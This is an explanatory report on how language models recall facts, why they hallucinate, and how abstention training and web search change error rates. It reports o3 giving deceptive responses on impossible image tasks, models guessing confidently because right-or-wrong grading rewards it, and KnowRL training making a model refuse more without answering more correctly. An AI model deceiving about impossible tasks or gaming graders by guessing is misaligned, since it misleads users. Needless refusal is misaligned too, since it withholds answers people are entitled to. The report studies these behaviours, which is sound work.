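In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the blog post gives 5–15%, the paper gives both 5–15% and 5–20%, and the paper's detailed results imply roughly 4–19%. These percentages can be based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had failed to store only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them.

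This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The questions rarely require combining several facts, so multi-step reasoning can explain little of the gain. More varied answers can't explain it either, because models trained to think became more consistently correct across the eight attempts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this works. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two tests, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. They found two effects.

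One way thinking helps a model recall facts is by giving it more computation before it answers, since a model does a fixed amount of processing for each token. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come just from turning on thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

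The second effect is priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. With thinking turned off, the same model did considerably better when given this list than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it did so after reading its own list of the other nine.

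Thinking helped most when a model got up to 100 attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. With that many attempts, a model can produce the right year by luck, so this measure overstates its knowledge. The gains on a single attempt are smaller but more relevant to users.

### When thinking leads to wrong answers

The model generates the related facts itself, so they can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in each of its own reasoning traces, this time with web search turned on. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%.

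Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those containing false facts were still less accurate, but the difference was much smaller. Even that comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the errors, since an attempt that starts badly could produce both.

Selecting only reasoning traces that contained factual claims, all of them correct, raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This shows room for improvement, but it isn't a closed-book result because the selection relied on web search. A developer would have to train the model to produce such traces without that help.

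Asking a model to think step by step does not fully replace training it to think. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, this instruction made the models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but it also made them less consistent, so a user who asks only once could easily get a wrong answer.

More reasoning doesn't always improve recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for old stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Raising the reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often the models gave the right value, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept a proposed value, whether true or false. Recalling related facts probably offers little help with a lottery number. There is also evidence that some reasoning models are more likely to guess when they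 don't have the answer.

### Training models to recall

Developers have mostly trained models to think about mathematics and programming, which may not best prepare them to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt told models that already think by default to think step by step. Recall by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, while the same instruction didn't help with mathematics. The gains are small, but they suggest that the models' usual thinking isn't well suited to recall. Ma and Hewitt also found that reinforcement learning could improve recall.

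Training can also improve recall when models answer without thinking first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions directly and trained them to make correct answers more likely by rewarding those answers. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so the models couldn't just memorize the answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 50% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

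Most of the answers recovered by training were probably already in the models. When Yang and colleagues drew 256 answers per question, the original models produced nearly as many correct ones as the trained models did. Training had made correct answers that previously appeared only occasionally the most likely ones. Of the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about half of those where 9 to 16 of 128 sampled answers had been right, but only 6–13% of those where none had.

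The gains were much less impressive on rare facts. On PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained five to eight points, but ordinary training on example answers had already given them five or six. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5% accuracy, none of the methods produced a meaningful gain. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers to reward. These small models had probably never stored most of the SimpleQA facts, in which case no amount of recall training would have been enough.

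### Could the passages give the answers away?

The main doubt about WikiProfile is that a capable model might complete a passage by guessing the missing words, without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that were hard to guess, but its instructions included a questionable example, which listed "tennis player" as an excellent answer for a passage describing Liam Broady as a British professional. Later checks removed about two thirds of the candidates, probably including many of the easy ones, but stronger models could still have guessed some of the rest.

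The gains from thinking are good evidence of recall failure, even if the passages revealed every answer. Without seeing any article text, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 87% of the facts with thinking and 72% without it, a gain of 15 points. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the 87%, because the model had to pass all four questions about a fact. It must therefore have stored most of those facts. For GPT-5, the gain was about 22 points. The passages matter only for the 11–12% of facts that the models never recalled, some of which they may not have stored at all.

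A direct test of guessing would use passages about events after a model's training data ends. The model couldn't have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it guesses correctly. WikiProfile includes a fossil's loan to a museum in December 2024, so the researchers could at least sort its facts by date.

Drawing the facts from Wikipedia is a more serious limit. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and caution that the findings may not apply elsewhere. They also discarded facts when a web search gave several answers or needed clarification, which probably removed some of the least documented ones. Even the least-viewed fifth is therefore much better documented than a fact that appears on one local website, so we can't extend the finding that leading models have stored 95–98% of the facts to all rare facts.

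### How storage and recall limits fit together

A model's accuracy is roughly the share of facts it has stored multiplied by the share of those it can recall. The table applies this to Gemini 3 Pro's results without thinking on the least-viewed fifth of WikiProfile, and to a hypothetical set of much rarer facts.

| Facts | Stored | Recalled, of those stored | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect recall | Accuracy with perfect storage |
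|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-viewed Wikipedia pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 60% | 94.5% | 63% |
| Much rarer facts (invented figures) | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Better recall could remove most of the errors on the first set, but even perfect recall would leave 80% of the second set wrong. The WikiProfile results and the evidence on model size can therefore both be right.

Li's probes, which test much rarer facts, fit this explanation. Thinking helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the hardest one, presumably because models had stored too little there for thinking to recover. Thinking can still help a large model recall quite rare facts, though. In the second-hardest tier, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5% to 46.4%.

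Whether storage or recall limits accuracy also depends on the model. Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts tested, while GPT-5 had stored nearly all of them. Small models could therefore still gain a lot from storing more of these facts, while the largest models would gain more from better recall.

Models store some facts too weakly to recall them easily. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training progressed. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the answers and more slowly the ability to check them.

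GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same stages when tested on real data. For the most thinly documented events, the models could neither produce nor check the value. With more coverage they could check it, and with still more they could do both. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. On lottery numbers, the models didn't fully reach the last stage for any year from 2002 to 2024.

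Many failures to recall rare facts may therefore result from weak storage, which a passage or a list of options can make up for by providing a cue. If so, varied rewrites of rare documents, such as those Lin and colleagues used in Active Reading, could improve recall as well as storage, because they give the model more chances to learn each fact in different wordings and in both directions.

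## Guessing, abstaining and post-training

When a model has never stored a fact or can't recall it, it can guess or decline to answer. Pre-training makes guessing the default. Post-training, in which developers then train the model on example answers and reward good responses, can make guessing less or more common, sometimes abruptly. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Its successor, released in August 2025, answered only 26% incorrectly, with almost the same accuracy.

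### Why pre-training leads to guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the default to a link between writing true statements and judging whether statements are true. A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to judge whether statements are true, so a model that judges poorly must also write some false ones.

To make this exact, the researchers imagine a mixture of statements. Half come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are plausible false statements picked at random. They turn the language model into a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that:

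error rate ≥ 2 × misjudged share − V/E − δ

- The error rate is how often the model writes a false statement.
- The misjudged share is the part of the mixture that the judge gets wrong.
- V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small for facts such as birthdays, which have one right answer and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes the statements that the judge accepts and how often they occur in the training text.

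The proof adds up the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10% of what it writes. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is well calibrated, the judge would also reject about 10% of what the model writes. Hardly any of this rejected text can be true, because there are only V true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/E, for a total of at most V/E. The model therefore writes false statements about 20% of the time, twice the 10% of the mixture that the judge got wrong.

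If a birthday never appears in the training text, no judge can do better than a coin toss at telling whether a given date is correct. It will misjudge about 50% of dates, and a calibrated model that gives a date will almost always be wrong. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the paper, OpenAI compares predicting birthdays to sorting photos of pets by the animals' birthdays, which no algorithm could do reliably.

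The argument depends on δ being small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too little probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, raising their probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss, so training would tend to raise them. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good responses.

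### The bound from facts seen once

The best-known result in this theory estimates the error rate from the number of facts that appear exactly once in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an early version, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and to the answer "I don't know".

Suppose that in a large collection of statements about birthdays, 20% concern people whose birthday appears only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the same share of further statements from that source, about 20%, will concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. A model trained on this collection can only guess those birthdays, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it gives a date as often as people do in the training text, it will get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

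The full bound subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, s is the share of one-offs among N training statements. With s = 20%, E = 364 and N = 1 billion, the second and third terms are each about 0.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. With N = 1,000, the third term is larger than 1, so the lower bound is negative and doesn't constrain the error rate.

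The number of facts seen once indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text, but the model doesn't have to get the once-seen facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner could come close to the bound by remembering every fact it saw, including those it saw only once. Real models forget most facts that they see only once or a few times, so their errors on rare facts should be well above this minimum.

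The bound also assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience select hard questions, so the bound can't predict a score on either test. The bound does explain why accuracy improves only slowly with more training text. New text repeats some birthdays that had appeared only once, but it also mentions other people for the first time.

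### When a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining.

If a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of p − k × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Declining scores zero, which is why the break-even probability is k / (1 + k), as noted earlier. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence:

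| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points, so that answering and abstaining have the same expected score at confidence t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses can each score best under a different penalty. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model could score best at every setting, because it could adjust how readily it answers.

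Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified in effect sets the threshold at zero. The net score on AA-Omniscience sets it at 50%, but the models are not told this.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable only in base models, which have had no post-training. They are replying to writers who have concluded that it is unavoidable in general, as in Lauren Leffer's 2024 *Scientific American* article "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in ordinary text, but a finished product does not have to imitate ordinary text.

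This reply is correct, but the program it describes isn't very useful. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that declines to answer more often moves towards the second outcome.

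OpenAI argues that rising accuracy alone will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will never reach 100%. It also argues that small models can avoid hallucinating. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The claim that grading makes hallucinations persist has weaker support than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found right-or-wrong grading in nine. This shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much it affects training, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers also respond very differently to the same leaderboards. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer most questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined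 hardly any. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter at least as much as the grading.

### Training that changes guessing

Researchers knew before this debate that post-training could make guessing worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on information that was new to the model could lower hallucination rates at first, but the rates later rose. This is probably because a model trained to give specific answers to questions beyond its knowledge learns the facts in the examples and also learns to answer other questions beyond its knowledge.

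Reinforcement learning can also discourage guessing if developers reward models for admitting what they can't do. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests, describes giving the model partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that they were impossible. The results were much better for obvious obstacles than for gaps in memory. In a test with questions about images that OpenAI had removed, deceptive responses fell from 87% for o3, the previous reasoning model, to 9% for GPT-5 with thinking. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not account for all of either change. Still, a missing image is easy to detect, while a model that lacks a fact may rate a false answer as likely.

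Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, compare a method that encourages abstention with one that rewards well-documented claims. The abstention method, KnowRL, trains a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge. Their own method, CorVer, works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a question, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A small program picks out a subject and an object from each sentence, such as a person and a city.
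3. A search index counts how often the two appear close together in Wikipedia.
4. A sentence earns 0.1 points if the count is at least 20 and nothing if it is between 5 and 19. It loses 0.1 points for a count of 1 to 4 and 0.2 points for a count of zero.
5. The final answer earns a separate reward if it is correct. Wrong answers and refusals get the same penalty.

The counts are a rough guide to truth. In a sample of 700 sentences that the researchers checked by hand, 24% were correct when the count was zero and 81% when it was at least 20. The model uses the index only during training and answers test questions without it. These are some of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

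| Model | Extra training | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 74.7 | 32.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KnowRL | 71.1 | 29.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CorVer | 81.5 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 52.3 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | KnowRL | 44.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | CorVer | 57.6 | 22.2 | 4.2 |

Across six models, CorVer raised accuracy by an average of 8 points on PopQA but only 2 points on SimpleQA, probably because small models have stored so few of the facts SimpleQA tests. KnowRL lowered accuracy, and training Qwen3 4B for longer made it refuse more often without answering more questions correctly.

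Fan and colleagues count refusals and wrong answers together, so the effect on wrong answers is unknown. KnowRL could easily have made the models more trustworthy despite their lower accuracy. If a model used to decline many questions and now attempts them, CorVer could have increased its number of wrong answers. Penalizing refusals and errors equally creates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

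CorVer's sentence reward can also penalize true sentences about rare facts. A true sentence about an obscure village will often have a count of zero, so the reward penalizes it as much as a fabricated one. The reward for a correct final answer offsets this in training, but a method that relies on counts will tend to favor well-documented facts.

### Similar knowledge, different hallucination rates

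OpenAI's SimpleQA results for the GPT-5 family, measured without web access, show how much guessing can vary among one company's models. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the table labels it "wrong". The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
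| GPT-5 without thinking | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini with thinking | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5 nano with thinking | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The two smallest GPT-5 models declined to answer more than half of the questions, while the full-size model guessed on nearly 90% of those it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Its training may have put more weight on abstention for the small models. The small models may also have lacked a plausible answer more often, but that can't be the main reason, because o4-mini had about as little factual knowledge as GPT-5 mini and declined almost no questions.

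A hypothetical example shows how much these numbers can change when only the threshold changes. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and can accurately estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. That chance is 95% for each of 20 questions, 60% for each of another 20, 25% for each of another 20, and 2.5% for each of the remaining 40.

| Answers only if its chance is above | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
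|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 63 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 36 | 24 | 40 | 38% |
| 50% | 31 | 9 | 60 | 13% |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 80 | 1% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 100% to 1%. A similar range of thresholds could account for much of the spread in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, from about 4% to over 90%.

When a model abstains, it withholds some correct answers along with the wrong ones, and it withholds more of them as the threshold rises. In the example, raising the threshold from 0% to 10% withholds one correct answer and 39 wrong ones. Raising it from 50% to 90% withholds 12 correct answers and just eight wrong ones, which makes sense only where errors are very harmful.

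The change from o4-mini to GPT-5 mini resembles the first step, which loses few correct answers. Accuracy fell by two percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by 49. If the two models have about the same knowledge, abstaining was worthwhile unless a correct answer is worth about 25 times as much as avoiding a wrong one. In that case, GPT-5 mini must also have been fairly good at identifying the questions it would get wrong, because declining 52% of the questions at random would have cut o4-mini's accuracy from 24% to about 12%.

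Other models have lost far more of their correct answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on Li's probes. KnowRL training reduced Qwen3 4B's already small number of correct answers on SimpleQA by about five sixths.

These drawbacks probably affect mainly rare facts, where models have the least reason to be confident. In the 2023 Head-to-Tail test, GPT-4 declined far more questions about obscure subjects than about popular ones. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on the popular subjects and 54% on the obscure ones. Declining more often kept its answers about obscure subjects nearly as reliable as the rest.

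### OpenAI's own error figures

OpenAI has published error rates for most of its models, but on a series of different tests. Results on PersonQA, an early in-house set of questions about people, got worse in April 2025. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, which relays a *New York Times* report, o3 hallucinated more than twice as often as the earlier reasoning model o1, and o4-mini hallucinated on 48% of questions. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why the rates had risen.

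A lack of knowledge explains much of o4-mini's result. Puneet Anand, who compiled figures from OpenAI's reports, lists PersonQA accuracy of 36% for o4-mini and 78% for GPT-4.5, a model without built-in thinking from two months earlier. GPT-4.5's error rate was only 19%. If both error rates are shares of all questions, as on SimpleQA, o4-mini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 75% of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-4.5 did so on 86%. o4-mini therefore guessed somewhat less readily, but it gave more wrong answers because it knew less.

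The rise for o3 seems to be different. In OpenAI's later SimpleQA figures, o3 declined almost no questions, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, declined 9% and was right less often. A model that stops declining gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Reasoning, which observers blamed, doesn't have to lead to more guessing, since GPT-5 mini also reasons and declines half the time.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra emphasize conversations drawn from ChatGPT and don't include PersonQA. OpenAI found that GPT-5 with thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3 on prompts typical of real use, with web browsing available. A language model graded the claims and agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time.

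Later error rates for such prompts rose and then fell. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI, gives the share of false claims as 1.1% for GPT-5 with thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%.

From 2026, OpenAI has mostly compared each model with a recent predecessor on prompts chosen to be difficult:

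- **GPT-5.5 Instant** made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol** made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, OpenAI reported at its launch. After an update in August 2026, responses with an error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.
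- **GPT-6 Astra** made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

Multiplying these reductions together would not give a long-run trend, because the models and prompts change from one comparison to the next. Testing on conversations that earlier models got wrong also makes a newer model look good, as SimpleQA's question selection does. The tests don't sort errors by how rare the facts are.

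OpenAI's page *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* (October 2026) advertises "a significant step up on factuality". Blake (2026) writes in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that, according to OpenAI, factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. Blake, probably wrongly, treats 16.7% as the lowest rate businesses should expect in practice. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, again concerns cases that users had flagged. OpenAI warned about the same kind of test for Astra that errors are much less common in ordinary use, and the same should be true for Terra if the 16.7% comes from that test.

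### A launch figure that changed twice

The published error rate for GPT-6 Astra changed within hours of its launch on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, followed it through archived copies of the announcement:

| Time of copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
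| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI also gives the restored figures on its *GPT-6 Astra* page, where it attributes them to an internal hallucination benchmark. It told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. That variation is as large as an error rate of 4.2%.

Both models' rates fell two to three points and then returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a change in the grading or the set of questions than random variation between runs. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI's report on the model gives so little detail. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that it doesn't even include the number of test items.

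Astra did better than Sol in every version, so it is fairly certain to be an improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Astra's error rate was 66% lower than Sol's by the first set of figures and 79% lower by the second.

### Policy steps and gradual gains

How often models guess has changed abruptly with developers' decisions, sometimes reversing direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed far less on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro had. OpenAI's models guessed more with o3 and much less with GPT-5 mini. Smaller shifts can happen without a new model name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

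A smooth curve fitted to such changes would predict little. A developer could halve its model's wrong answers on rare facts in the next release by raising the confidence threshold for answering, or reverse the gain by lowering it because users complain about refusals.

Steady progress is more plausible in a model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the invented example, a model with perfect judgment would give all 37 correct answers and decline the other 63 questions. Measuring progress towards that requires testing each model at several stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Most published results give only one data point per model, so they don't separate this ability from the developer's choice of threshold.

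## Retrieval and web search

A model that lacks a fact can also look it up, which removes most errors on short questions whose answers are on the web. GPT-5 with thinking gets 55% of SimpleQA questions right from memory and 95% with web search. Search helps less with longer answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models for detailed answers with citations, and even the best model with search failed about 30% of the checks.

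### Six steps from question to cited answer

To answer with the help of search, a model has to decide to search, write a query, find a page that contains the fact, confirm that the page is about the right subject, read it correctly and cite it. Most of these steps are harder when the subject is obscure. Suppose a user asks when a little-known Portuguese sculptor named Maria Santos was born, and the only source is one gallery's exhibition catalog. (The sculptor is invented.)

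The model first has to determine that it needs to search. An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models often misjudge this for obscure subjects. They wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about artworks and papers that don't exist. Models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has encountered enough traces of a real item to make a guess worth trying, but none of an invented one. A model that searches only when a name seems unfamiliar could make the same mistake and give a birth year for Santos from memory.

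A model's stored knowledge can affect its answers even when it searches, because writing a good query often takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, a model that has learned that Maria Santos worked in Braga can add the city to its query, while a model that has only her name will get results about many other women with the same name.

The search engine then has to find the catalog. Dozens of pages repeat a famous artist's birth year, so missing one makes no difference, but the search for Santos fails if the catalog isn't in the engine's index. Search engines also return short extracts of pages, and Fan and colleagues note that these can leave out evidence in a table, a footnote or a later section. A model that reads only the extracts could conclude that the year isn't available.

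Shared names can be worse than missing pages, because the model can use a page about another Maria Santos as the source for a false answer. Even people who write test questions struggle with shared names. Li's probes, for example, contained ambiguous names.

The model can also misread the right page, for example by mistaking the year of Santos's first exhibition for her birth year. Or it can give the right year but cite the gallery's home page, which doesn't mention it. Few users would notice, because checking citations is slow. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and check a little over 120 claims about research papers, or roughly five minutes per claim.

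Small failure rates compound across the steps. If a model completes each of the first five steps 99% of the time for famous subjects, it will get about 95% of the answers right. At 90% per step for obscure subjects, it will get about 59% right. These success rates are invented, and a model that notices a failure can search again, but the example shows how search could work well in general and still leave a large gap between famous and obscure subjects.

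### Early experiments with retrieval

The first studies of rare facts also tested whether retrieval could help. Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models text before each question from Natural Questions.

In one version of the experiment, the models received a 300-word extract from the Wikipedia page known to contain the answer, so they didn't need to search. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. Models usually do worse on questions with fewer relevant training documents, but here they did best on the questions with the fewest, as did people given the text. Kandpal and colleagues think questions about rare facts tend to be simpler once the reader has the relevant text.

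In the other version, a program had to find the text. It used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. The models read the three highest-ranked paragraphs from Wikipedia. They did better than without retrieval at every level of rarity, and gained the most on rare facts, where their accuracy was no longer low. But BM25 was slightly less likely to find the answer when a fact had few training documents.

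Together, these results suggest that a model given the right text can read a rare fact as easily as a common one, but that the text is somewhat harder to find. The test was fairly easy for retrieval because every answer was in Wikipedia and the program searched nothing else. The program did not have to rank poor-quality pages or find facts that appear only on a local website.

Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that retrieval helped most on questions about unpopular subjects but could lower accuracy on popular ones. A model that answered correctly without retrieval sometimes answered incorrectly when given a misleading passage. The researchers proposed adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold, set separately for each type of question. This was more accurate than searching every time and saved money.

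Popularity is a crude basis for deciding whether to search, because the system would also let the model answer from memory when asked for a rare fact about a famous person, such as the date of Carrie Underwood's Gold album. Current models can make this decision based on the specific fact requested. But they then depend on their estimate of whether they can answer correctly from memory, which is least reliable for half-familiar subjects.

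### Short questions with and without search

SimpleQA offers the clearest comparison, because models have answered the same questions with and without search. Fan and colleagues cite accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o built for searching, and 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. In OpenAI's tests without search, GPT-4o scored 44% and GPT-5 with thinking scored 55%.

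For GPT-5, search cut missed questions from 45 to 5 per 100. About 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement. Search also narrowed the gap between the two models from 11 points to 5. On questions like these, having search matters much more than having the newer model, since the older model with search did far better than the newer one without it.

SimpleQA probably overstates how well search would work on the rarest facts. People had already found support for every answer on at least two websites, so the test has no equivalent of the catalog with Maria Santos's birth year. The questions and answers are also public, and a model with search could find a copy.

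Search also reduces errors in longer text. On FActScore, a test that splits biographies into single claims and checks each one, OpenAI reports that the share of false claims by GPT-5 with thinking fell from 3.7% without web browsing to 1.0% with it.

Google's FACTS suite tests both memory and search, but with different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the closed-book part has 2,104 questions, half of them private. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the suite uses the Brave search engine for web search. It also notes that Google's own model leads the ranking, although the private questions make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

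### How HalluHard checks citations

HalluHard tests whether a model's sources support what it writes. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote 50 more in the style of past California bar exams.
- **Research (250).** A language model wrote these from the abstracts of papers published by 2023. Half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
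- **Medicine (250).** These are exam-style questions based on published clinical guidelines.
- **Programming (200).** These ask for code in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

The model gives three answers per conversation. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. For each claim, the grading software works as follows:

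1. It searches for the cited source and other evidence, in up to five rounds.
2. It downloads full pages and PDF files and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
3. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

For code, the software instead looks for packages, functions or function arguments that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

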